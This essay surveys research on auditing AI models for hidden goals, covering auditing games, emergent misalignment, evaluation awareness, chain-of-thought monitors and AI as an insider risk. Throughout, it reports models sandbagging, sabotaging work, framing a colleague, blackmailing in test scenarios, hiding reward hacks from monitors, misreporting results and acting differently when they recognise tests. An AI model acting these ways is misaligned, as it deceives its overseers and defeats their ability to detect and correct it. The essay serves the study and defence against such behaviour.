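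The five held-back biases are the best evidence that the model had a goal. The rebuilt model exploited them even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. A model that had only learned a set of habits would have been unlikely to do this, so the rebuilt model seems to have learned something more general, such as "do whatever reward models like".

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated Anthropic's original model discovered its hidden objective. One of their methods used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into "features", some of which match ideas people can recognise. The researchers also tried getting the model to write something other than the assistant's side of a conversation. With one version of this method, 11.4% of the samples revealed information about the biases.

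The same method revealed almost nothing on the rebuilt model, so a method that works on one model may fail on another with nearly the same planted goal. The model's makers did find an internal feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, but without a blue team they couldn't tell whether the feature would have led anyone to the goal.

Three wins out of four is also a very small sample, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay the game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time and often lost because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they won 42% of the time. The agents may do worse elsewhere, because Anthropic used this same game to develop them. They depended on two kinds of tool, one for looking inside the model and one for searching its training data by meaning.

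A developer can examine its own training data, whereas a security team rarely gets to read an intruder's notes. The developer has this advantage even if nobody planted the goal.

### Innocent models under suspicion

The UK AI Security Institute made its game harder by including benign models. The game was about *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If a model sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. The red team prepared two models that underperformed under certain conditions and three benign ones (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). It gave two of the benign models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion.

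To win clearly, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each benign model, and to back every accusation with evidence that the referee could follow. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one model out of five correctly. It assigned more than 90% to all three benign models, and the only model it was willing to deploy was a sandbagger. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the team got two out of five right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

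The rules may have pushed the blue team towards extreme probabilities, but they don't explain why it misjudged one benign model. That model was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. The blue team had the same small model as its trusted reference, but still thought the copy was 95% likely to be a sandbagger. It expected more from a model of that apparent size and mistook ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

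The most useful approach in the second phase restored the performance that the sandbagging models were holding back. It sometimes improved benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants an accurate test score.

Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, counting a trial game, are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. They also trained the sandbagging models directly to underperform, and a model that decided by itself to underperform might be easier or harder to catch. In a forum post, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, they add that their sandbagging models probably weren't different enough from honest models whose full abilities testers had failed to draw out.

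The auditors did better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage or to behave well when tested. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the models and identified all five correctly.

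Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but its summary left this out, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models, which also behaved erratically. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, which is a good reason not to rely only on averages in an audit.

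One of the benign models misbehaved too, giving a plainly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. This was a distraction in the game because nobody had planted it, but it would have been a finding in a real audit.

### The same trait, planted differently

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted traits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each trait in four ways and had an AI investigator look for it. They told the investigator that there was a trait to find, and counted the attempt as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

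Success still depended heavily on how the trait was trained into the model. Averaged over the investigator's tools, the success rate was 51% for the easiest of the four training methods and 22% for the hardest. Models that had learned their trait from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. The best tool raised the overall success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58%, but most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. For the hardest group, no tool raised the rate by more than about two percentage points.

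In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. A quirk might be easier to find if the model shows it more often, so they adjusted each method until the quirk appeared about equally often. Their tools for looking inside the models still worked much better on some models than on others. Quirks worked into a model's normal training were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. That is worrying, because a goal that nobody planted would presumably also come from normal training.

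*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a trait can damage a model, so that it repeats itself or explains its reasoning unnaturally. The paper re-examined 19 of the Lottery models, and one common tool for reading a model's internal activity detected quirks more easily in those whose general abilities had suffered least. An unrealistic target can therefore make auditors seem less skilled than they are, as well as more skilled, so they can't simply discount their results on the assumption that planted traits are too easy to find.

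Pairing each model that has a planted trait with a control model partly solves the problem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) does this for five traits, including stopping long tasks early and arguing against the shutdown of an AI system. Each control was trained on the same user messages, but with good answers. If an auditor's tool flags both models, it has detected the training rather than the trait.

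### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues came across a trait that nobody had tried to train into a model. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about programming. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow task leads to misbehavior in unrelated areas.

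Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code paired with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned in their tests. Insecure code alone therefore didn't seem to cause the misalignment, which apparently depended on what the answers implied about the assistant giving them.

OpenAI researchers then got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they only rewarded wrong answers, without showing the model any examples. Inside the models they found a feature they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made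 a normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

In one sense, people did write these traits down. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text connected with such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, narrow training brings out a character the model had already learned from its training text, more than it creates a new goal.

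A blue team should easily catch a model that suggests bank robbery, but real training data is mixed, which makes misalignment much harder to see. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On eight standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers told the model to format its answers like Python code, 22% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the data.

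They got a similar result with recipes. One in five training recipes was for a fish dish and contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Later training on harmless examples can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that 200 such examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python format, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned.

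Even a correct rate is little help in working out what is wrong with a model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, from deception to discrimination. Models with the same score on the standard questions often misbehaved in quite different ways, so a blue team that reports only the score hasn't yet told the developer what to fix.

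### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Emergent misalignment began with training data that no sensible developer would choose. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a more ordinary cause, reward hacking. Anthropic taught models a few ways to cheat on programming tests, either in their instructions or through synthetic documents, and then trained them on tasks from its real training runs where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat, but they also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and try to undermine oversight, although nobody had rewarded them for those other behaviors.

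Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with public models, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom got most of their models to cheat, but misalignment varied greatly from test to test. In runs where models had learned about cheating from documents, misalignment averaged 6% to 13%. Much of this came from one scenario, in which an AI trading assistant will get a larger role if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules. The models framed the colleague in 15% to 65% of trials. Rates on most other tests were below 10%.

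*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3. The experiment used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never did. OpenAI's researchers had reported an intermediate result, in which models that reward hacked on real coding tasks went on to deceive people and sabotage oversight more often but were not broadly misaligned.

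The remedy in these studies is to state in the training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but in Jose and Stastny's runs it became no more misaligned than models that had never cheated. This fits the idea that the harm comes from what cheating implies about the model's character. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, and Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions can leave misalignment that reappears when a later prompt resembles those instructions.

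Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the reassuring belief beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed every test of belief they used. It defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was *more* misaligned than models trained without the documents.

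This matters for auditing games because Anthropic's game and half of AuditBench also rely on synthetic documents. A planted belief can pass every direct test and still not shape later behaviour as a real belief would. The problem may be limited to beliefs that contradict what the model has already learned. When Jose and Stastny used documents to connect reward hacking with new ethical views, the models that learned to cheat took on those views. So a planted fondness for recommending films may be a fair target for auditors, but a planted goal that contradicts the rest of a model's training is more doubtful.

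### When nobody knows the answer

Planted goals and the unplanned ones seen so far are hard to find for different reasons. A red team usually plants one specific trait and trains the model not to reveal it. The emergently misaligned models had broad faults and often showed them openly, but sometimes only after a cue, such as a mention of fishing. A blue team that is good at interrogating a secretive model might miss such a fault because it never uses the cue.

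Biologists who study a disease in mice can compare the mice with human patients. Golechha and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't make this kind of comparison, because the dangerous models they want to understand don't exist yet. The best they can do is plant a trait in a model through a process that could plausibly happen by accident. Security teams have an advantage here because real intruders already exist, and CISA's red team could copy their methods.

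The difference affects how much confidence a clean audit justifies. Suppose a red team plants ten traits in a model, and auditors find seven of them, along with 14 problems that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the auditors have also found 70% of the unplanted problems, so six of 20 remain. If unplanted problems are only half as easy to find, the auditors have found 35% of them, so 26 of 40 remain. The auditors can't learn from the game which of these is true, so they can't use it to decide when to stop.

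Games also make accusations look more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose auditors catch 75% of guilty models and wrongly accuse 30% of innocent ones. In a game where two models out of five are guilty, about 62% of their accusations are correct. If only one real model in 50 has a hidden goal, about 5% of their accusations are correct. The UK blue team, which suspected every innocent model it saw, would do even worse.

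But an accusation doesn't need a referee if the auditors can show the model doing what they accuse it of. When Treutlein and colleagues' researcher found a model disabling a safety monitor that it had been asked to repair, anyone could read the conversation and try to reproduce the behaviour. Security teams' demand for a working demonstration is very useful because it prevents auditors from wrongly accusing a model on the basis of a clever theory alone.

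The unplanned cases also suggest where to look. An auditor who talks only to the finished model needs luck to find the right cue, but one who has seen insecure code in the training data will think of testing the model with prompts that look like code. Developers can also watch for cheating during training, which is when misalignment rose in Jose and Stastny's runs. OpenAI's toxic persona feature sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did. But the researchers found that feature by using questions already known to bring out the misbehavior to compare models before and after training.

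Future games could copy this situation more closely. The red team could plant only a cause, such as a small amount of bad data or a test that rewards cheating, without choosing the trait that the model develops. Since the red team wouldn't know the trait either, the referee would have to judge the blue team by whether others could reproduce its findings, as a developer has to do with a real model.

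## What happens when the model recognises the test or is trained on it?

A developer can reproduce a finding in every audit and still be wrong about a model that behaves differently outside the audit. Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in their sabotage game by not training the saboteurs to behave well in tests. Developers of real models can't rule it out, because their models increasingly recognise tests. Developers also retrain their models on whatever they find in tests, which can make the next test less informative.

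Security teams mostly avoid both problems. CISA's red team got into a federal agency through an unpatched device that would have responded the same way to a foreign spy. Once the agency had installed the patch, anyone could repeat the attack to see whether it still worked, since the device would not have adapted to the first attempt.

### From 13% to 0.4%

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text sometimes includes a comment that the situation looks like a test.

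In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train OpenAI's models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). They trained the models to reason about written rules against scheming before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the rate of covert actions by o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the rate at which o3 mentioned being in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%.

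After training, o3 may have become more honest, or only better at noticing tests. The figures allow a rough check if the rates of covert action and of mentioning a test cover the same runs. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in every run where it mentioned a test, had it not noticed, its covert action rate after training would have been 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. So the suspicions o3 wrote down can't account for most of the improvement, though unwritten ones might, since these figures don't measure them.

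Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the researchers tried to prevent the rise by filtering out training examples in which the model showed awareness of a test, but awareness rose anyway. He concludes that it emerges from training, not from a few badly built exercises. He also notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ended its training about as aware as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had trained the two differently. The filtering is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have suspected a test in the remaining examples without writing that down.

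### Suspicion in the system cards

Developers publish a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and known faults, with most important releases. In October 2025 Anthropic used one to explain why it was withholding the full results of some tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to the card, as quoted by Willison (2025), the tests were variants of only three stories, and in all three Haiku had often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic assumed that Haiku had suspected a test in many other runs too, and did not trust the results to represent real situations. A few months later, according to Longterm Wiki, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo could not meaningfully assess it.

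A model's chain-of-thought remarks about being tested are a poor measure of how often it suspects a test. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Anthropic's researchers therefore also looked at the model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

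In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. The website Live in the Future reports that the tool found unspoken suspicion of being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of safety tests involving destructive code, and less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to take part. The low rate in real conversations means the model was not equally suspicious in every setting.

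The share was higher still for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

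That is a serious omission. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects 43% of tests at random, the tests will show 57% of its true rate of misbehavior, and the developer can correct for this by multiplying by about 1.75. But if it suspects exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, they will show no misbehavior, and the developer cannot recover the true rate by multiplying. The notes on Mythos Preview suggest that the random case is too optimistic. The clearest written suspicions came mainly in scenarios that openly hinted at a test and in the most extreme scenarios, where developers most want to know what a model would do.

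OpenAI faces a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. It uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone will grade or reward an answer. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum critic found comparisons of metagaming in Astra and Sol, another OpenAI model, for only three tests. Sol metagamed more often in two of them, which is limited evidence that Astra is an improvement. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

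### When a wrong guess makes a model look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which a model working on its own meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they noticed a test.

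The proposed explanation is that models guess what a test is for. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess. For example, a model that meets a warning while cleaning up files may push past it if it thinks the exercise tests persistence, but will stop if it thinks the exercise tests caution. In an experiment that supports this explanation, telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective moved their scores substantially, and telling them an incorrect one moved their scores substantially in the opposite direction.

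A small outside experiment on Anthropic's models seems at first to contradict this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a *honeypot*, a task that offers a tempting chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of how AI agents behave. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

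But the added line both announced a test and gave a good hint that the test concerned the model's conduct, so the result for Fable 5.2 fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation quite well. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

If a model looks worse in tests than it is, developers could waste effort repairing faults that users never meet. They also can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount, because another model may guess differently. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between behavior in tests and in real use. That seems more useful than counting how often models mention tests, although it works only for decisions that also come up in real use.

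### Why security teams can keep people unaware

People also behave differently when they know they're being tested, so security teams don't announce their most realistic tests. CISA could keep its test attack secret from the defenders fairly easily because it ran on the network they used every day. If they had looked at the right logs, they would have seen much the same traces as a real intruder leaves.

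Keeping a test secret does not by itself prevent a model from recognising it. In the blackmail story that Summerfield and colleagues criticised, the incriminating email arrived just when the model had a reason to use it. A model may recognise a test from such a coincidence, even if nobody has told it anything. Models can also learn about published tests from their training text.

AI testers can repeat the same scenario thousands of times because a model normally starts each test with no memory of the last. Security teams lack this advantage, since staff who have been through one surprise exercise will probably watch for the next. AI testers lose it too if the developer later trains the model on the scenario.

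Security teams know a similar problem from honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract intruders so that defenders can study them. A honeypot is useful only while intruders believe it is real, and intruders are opponents with a reason to look for signs of a trap. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test without having any such reason. For example, a sycophantic model that noticed a test of flattery might become franker only because it had learned to answer tests that way.

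### Tests made from real use

One partial solution is to build tests from real deployment material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments to the auditor in Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool. They measured realism with a "win rate", based on how easily the audit transcripts can be told apart from real ones. In audits for reward hacking, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Indistinguishable transcripts would be expected to score about 50%.

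The tested models cheated about as often as before. Awareness may never have affected their cheating much, or the new audits may still not have been realistic enough to show the difference. Slater and colleagues, by contrast, saw reward hacking fall sharply in one pairing of models when the auditor had real software to imitate. Developers can't predict from either result how a different model would behave.

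Anthropic has also made Petri's own scenarios more realistic by revising them by hand until models mentioned being in a test less often. Anthropic expected this to reduce unspoken suspicion as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much. A developer who keeps scenarios because models don't mention a test may keep some in which they suspect one. Checking the revised scenarios with a tool that reads the models' internal activity would help, as long as nobody also revises the scenarios to pass that check.

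Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids invented stories that the model might see through. But the software around the conversation may still be simulated, which was the main source of their worst forecast. Replays also cover only what users have already asked for. A developer about to give a model control of a laboratory for the first time has no earlier conversations to replay, even though a reliable test would be most valuable then. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore lists simulated deployment as one method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

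### Patching a fault and training it away

Even a test that no model recognises can lose its value once the developer acts on the result. The trouble lies in how developers repair models. To patch ordinary software, a programmer finds the faulty lines and changes them. The patch may be superficial, blocking the demonstrated attack while leaving a related one open, but other programmers can read it and see what it does. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers in this way. (Some software flaws have no patch either, as with the processor weaknesses that Sinha and colleagues compare with AI flaws.)

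Retraining rewards the model for behaving differently on examples of the fault. Suppose a coding model cheats on a task and describes the cheat in its chain of thought, and the developer penalises every run in which a monitor spots this. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without saying so. Training favours whichever change is easier to learn, and the monitor flags fewer runs in both cases.

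Google came across such a case by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. It was a small run and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

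| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words associated with hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who had watched only the model's words would have reported a large improvement. Suppose the model hacked 1,000 times at the start, 112 of them silently. If hacking grew in line with its traces in the solutions, the same amount of work at the end would contain 1,260 hacks, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth, from 888 to about 801. Most of the 61% drop would therefore come from the model using fewer telltale words rather than mentioning fewer hacks.

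The traces in the solutions may not track hacking exactly, so these totals are rough. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one pair of small runs. Even after the drop, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so the monitor was less reliable but still of some use.

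How far this goes may depend on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. A developer can therefore rely on a monitor for some time before learning how easily the model could evade it.

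Google's remedy is to leave the chain of thought alone and penalise the cheating itself where graders can find it. That keeps the monitor independent, but the same problem remains elsewhere, because if graders catch only some kinds of cheating, training will discourage those and leave the others.

Fable 5.2 may be an example. On most tasks in a benchmark that peralice helped to build, it almost never cheated, and its average cheating rate across the whole benchmark was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. peralice first thought some of the remaining cases were grading errors, but found on closer reading that Fable had misreported numbers from its own code in ways that mattered to what the solution did. Fable also took unintended shortcuts on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. peralice concluded that Fable had improved greatly on recognisable honeypots, but that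 it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether training on similar honeypots caused this pattern.

### Training on tests also teaches what tests look like

Retraining can also lead the model to recognise tests again. A forum review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, describes a feedback loop in which training on tests makes later tests less reliable. In its best example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots very similar to some used in training. Over the later stages of training, the share of these honeypots in which Sonnet remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80%.

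Sonnet could have scored well on those honeypots because it had learned to resist temptation, or because it had learned to recognise this type of honeypot. Anthropic would need to test it with a different type of temptation to find out which. Developers can keep a test useful for longer by not training on it, but they probably can't keep it useful indefinitely, because o3 and o4-mini also became more aware of being tested during ordinary capabilities training, according to the same review.

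### What should a purple team share?

Purple teaming depends on the red team passing its findings to defenders quickly. This does little harm in a computer network, where a new alarm may still miss a variant of the attack but doesn't train the network to appear secure. If a red team gives its examples directly to the people who train a model, however, each test becomes a training example, and passing it later mainly shows that the model has learned that example.

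The usual precaution in machine learning is to hold some examples back from training. Suppose a red team collects 200 situations in which a model deceives its user. The developer trains on 100 of them and holds out the rest. Afterwards the model deceives the user in two of the situations it trained on and in 25 of the others. The 25 is a much better guide to what the training achieved. If the developer had trained on all 200, it would have seen only the reassuringly low rate of deception in situations the model had trained on.

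Held-out tests also become less reliable if developers use them to choose between models, because the winner's score makes it look better than it is, as it did for the best of 1,000 candidates. If 20 versions of the training all leave a true deception rate of 25%, the best of them will show about 17% on 100 held-out situations by luck, assuming independent results. The developer needs another test set that wasn't used to choose the model.

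There is still a good case for sharing examples. Any example held back might have improved the repair, and users have to live with the fault in the meantime. Outsiders also find problems that a developer has missed. After Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI wrote that the results had shown several areas for improvement, and that GPT-5 had since improved in one of them, cooperation with misuse. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI went further and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour so that researchers, other developers and policymakers could learn from them.

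Outsiders also can't find the mistakes in a secret test. Summerfield and colleagues could criticise the blackmail story because Anthropic had published it. A developer that announced only that its model had passed a private test would be asking for a lot of trust, particularly just before a profitable release.

A team can avoid much of the conflict by separating the people who need a finding from the people who would train on it. If a coding model edits its own tests, the staff who can block its access to them should be told immediately, because blocking access doesn't train the model. Staff who build monitors should also be told immediately, provided nobody uses the monitors' verdicts as a reward. The people who train the model need to know the general type of failure and have some examples of it, but they don't need the exact situations that will later be used to evaluate their work.

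Tests written after training can replace some of the secrecy. When OpenAI revised its account of Astra's alignment tests, it specified which ones it had built after training. A model can't have trained on a test that didn't exist, and the developer can publish the test as soon as it has finished using it. The red team then has to keep writing new tests that differ in more than the names and the setting, or a model trained on the old ones may still recognise them.

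How many examples to hold back from training also depends on the failure. Ordinary users start new conversations about their relationships and business plans every day, so a developer can share nearly all its examples of sycophancy and draw a fresh sample next month. Situations that would reveal a hidden goal are much harder to find. An auditing team that finds one has more reason to keep a few similar situations out of training, even while it reports the finding to everyone who can limit the damage.

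## Can the model itself be treated as the adversary?

No set of tests can prove that a model has no hidden goal, so a developer might plan for the possibility that it has one. AI control researchers do this by studying which safeguards would still limit the harm if a model worked against its developers. Security departments have long had a similar worry about their employees, which they call insider risk.

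### Rules written for people

In June 2026 Apollo Research urged the US government to extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models. Its memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), reduces the official definitions to two elements: an insider has authorised access to information, networks, staff or other important resources, and then does something that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

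The US policy of 2012 covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so it does not require intent. A clerk who emails a secret file to the wrong address exposes it just as a spy would. An agency can therefore restrict a model's access without first deciding whether a model can intend anything.

Models clearly meet the first element. According to the memorandum, they now run on the US military's classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The evidence for the second element comes mostly from experiments, such as the blackmail story and the sabotaged code that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Pistillo and colleagues concede that models won't necessarily behave this way in real use. They also cite a few real incidents, including one in 2025 in which a coding tool wiped a software company's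 database.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that enforce them may not cover models at all. They suggest that models might therefore be a greater risk than people. That doesn't follow from the wording alone, because a model is also software, and the Pentagon has separate security grades for the systems that models run on. But those grades determine where a model may run, and there may be nobody responsible for watching what it does there.

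The memorandum makes three recommendations:

1. Test each model adversarially in the setting where the agency will use it, to learn whether it can misuse its access and how prone it is to do so.
2. Monitor the model continuously once it is in use, and report and block any attempt.
3. Add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both the tests and the monitoring.

Agencies should also decide beforehand which conduct disqualifies a model from access, and how they would contain the model, revoke its permissions and review the case. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy when its testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o.

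### How similar are the two kinds of insider?

The memorandum's boldest claim is that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, because both meet the two elements of the definition. But a careless clerk and a foreign agent also meet both elements, and no agency would handle them the same way. A better test is whether measures that work on people also work on models.

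*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) approaches this question from personnel security, the profession that vets staff. Martin and Mercer judge whether a person deserves trust by four qualities: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over to AI systems reasonably well, but benign intentions less clearly. They also admit that many of their profession's practices have limited evidence behind them, so some may be of doubtful value even for people.

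Limiting access carries over well, since an agency can give a model only the permissions its task requires, as it does with staff. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, doubts that this will be enough inside AI companies. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, he contrasts a company's users with its engineers. Facebook can use fixed, automatic rules to stop users from reading strangers' messages. Engineers need much wider access to do their jobs, so companies have colleagues review their code and approve sensitive commands. Shlegeris expects AIs working as engineers to need the same wide access and, like users, to outnumber the people guarding against them.

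Commenters on the post were more hopeful. One guessed that a company could get 80% of the benefit from 20% of the access. Another pointed out that a person would quit if they had to ask permission for each of a thousand identical steps, while a model can do so with little delay. Narrow permissions may therefore be more practical for models than for people. But checking each permission separately isn't enough. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a series of authorised actions can add up to something nobody meant to authorise. For example, a model allowed to read personnel files and send email can email someone a personnel file.

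Logging carries over too, since software can record everything a model reads and writes. Working out afterwards why the model did something is harder. Chu cites a benchmark in which every tool for running AI agents lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to trace the causes of an action.

Continuous vetting means checking cleared staff throughout their employment. It matters because, as Martin and Mercer note, most known human insiders turned against their employers only after joining. A model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, but its instructions, memory and tools change. An agency can rerun its tests after every such change and treat each new version as a new employee.

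Investigators can look into a new employee's past, but a new model has little history beyond its test results. Its predecessor's record is weak evidence because training may have changed the trait in question. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted quite differently to the same added line about a benchmark. However, the developer has access to the training data and can repeat tests, which partly makes up for the missing history.

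Deterrence carries over worst to AI models. Employees know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and Shlegeris notes that this also limits how often they can try to get around security measures. One commenter observed that current AI agents have nothing to gain from good behavior or lose from bad behavior. A threat may even backfire. In one version of the blackmail story, the threat of replacement gives the model a reason to blackmail someone.

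Dismissal also works differently for models. A company that fires one bad developer out of 100 loses 1% of its developers. Another commenter pointed out that if all 100 are copies of one model, any restriction has to apply to all of them. The company may therefore hesitate to act on a single incident. But a successful repair also improves all 100 copies, whereas retraining one employee doesn't improve the others.

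### Two reviewers who fail together

Many organisations require two people to approve a dangerous action. This two-person rule works well as long as the reviewers don't make the same mistakes.

Let *p* be the probability that a reviewer approves a harmful action, and let *r* be the correlation between the two reviewers' failures. If they fail independently, *r* is 0. If they always fail on the same actions, *r* is 1. The probability that both fail is

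*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability for independent reviewers. The second is the extra risk from shared failures. If each reviewer misses 1% of harmful actions, the results are:

| Correlation between the reviewers' failures | Harmful actions that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 1% |

Even a small correlation between two reviewers' errors, such as 0.1, lets harmful actions through 11 times as often as when their errors are independent. If the reviewers are identical copies, the second catches nothing that the first misses.

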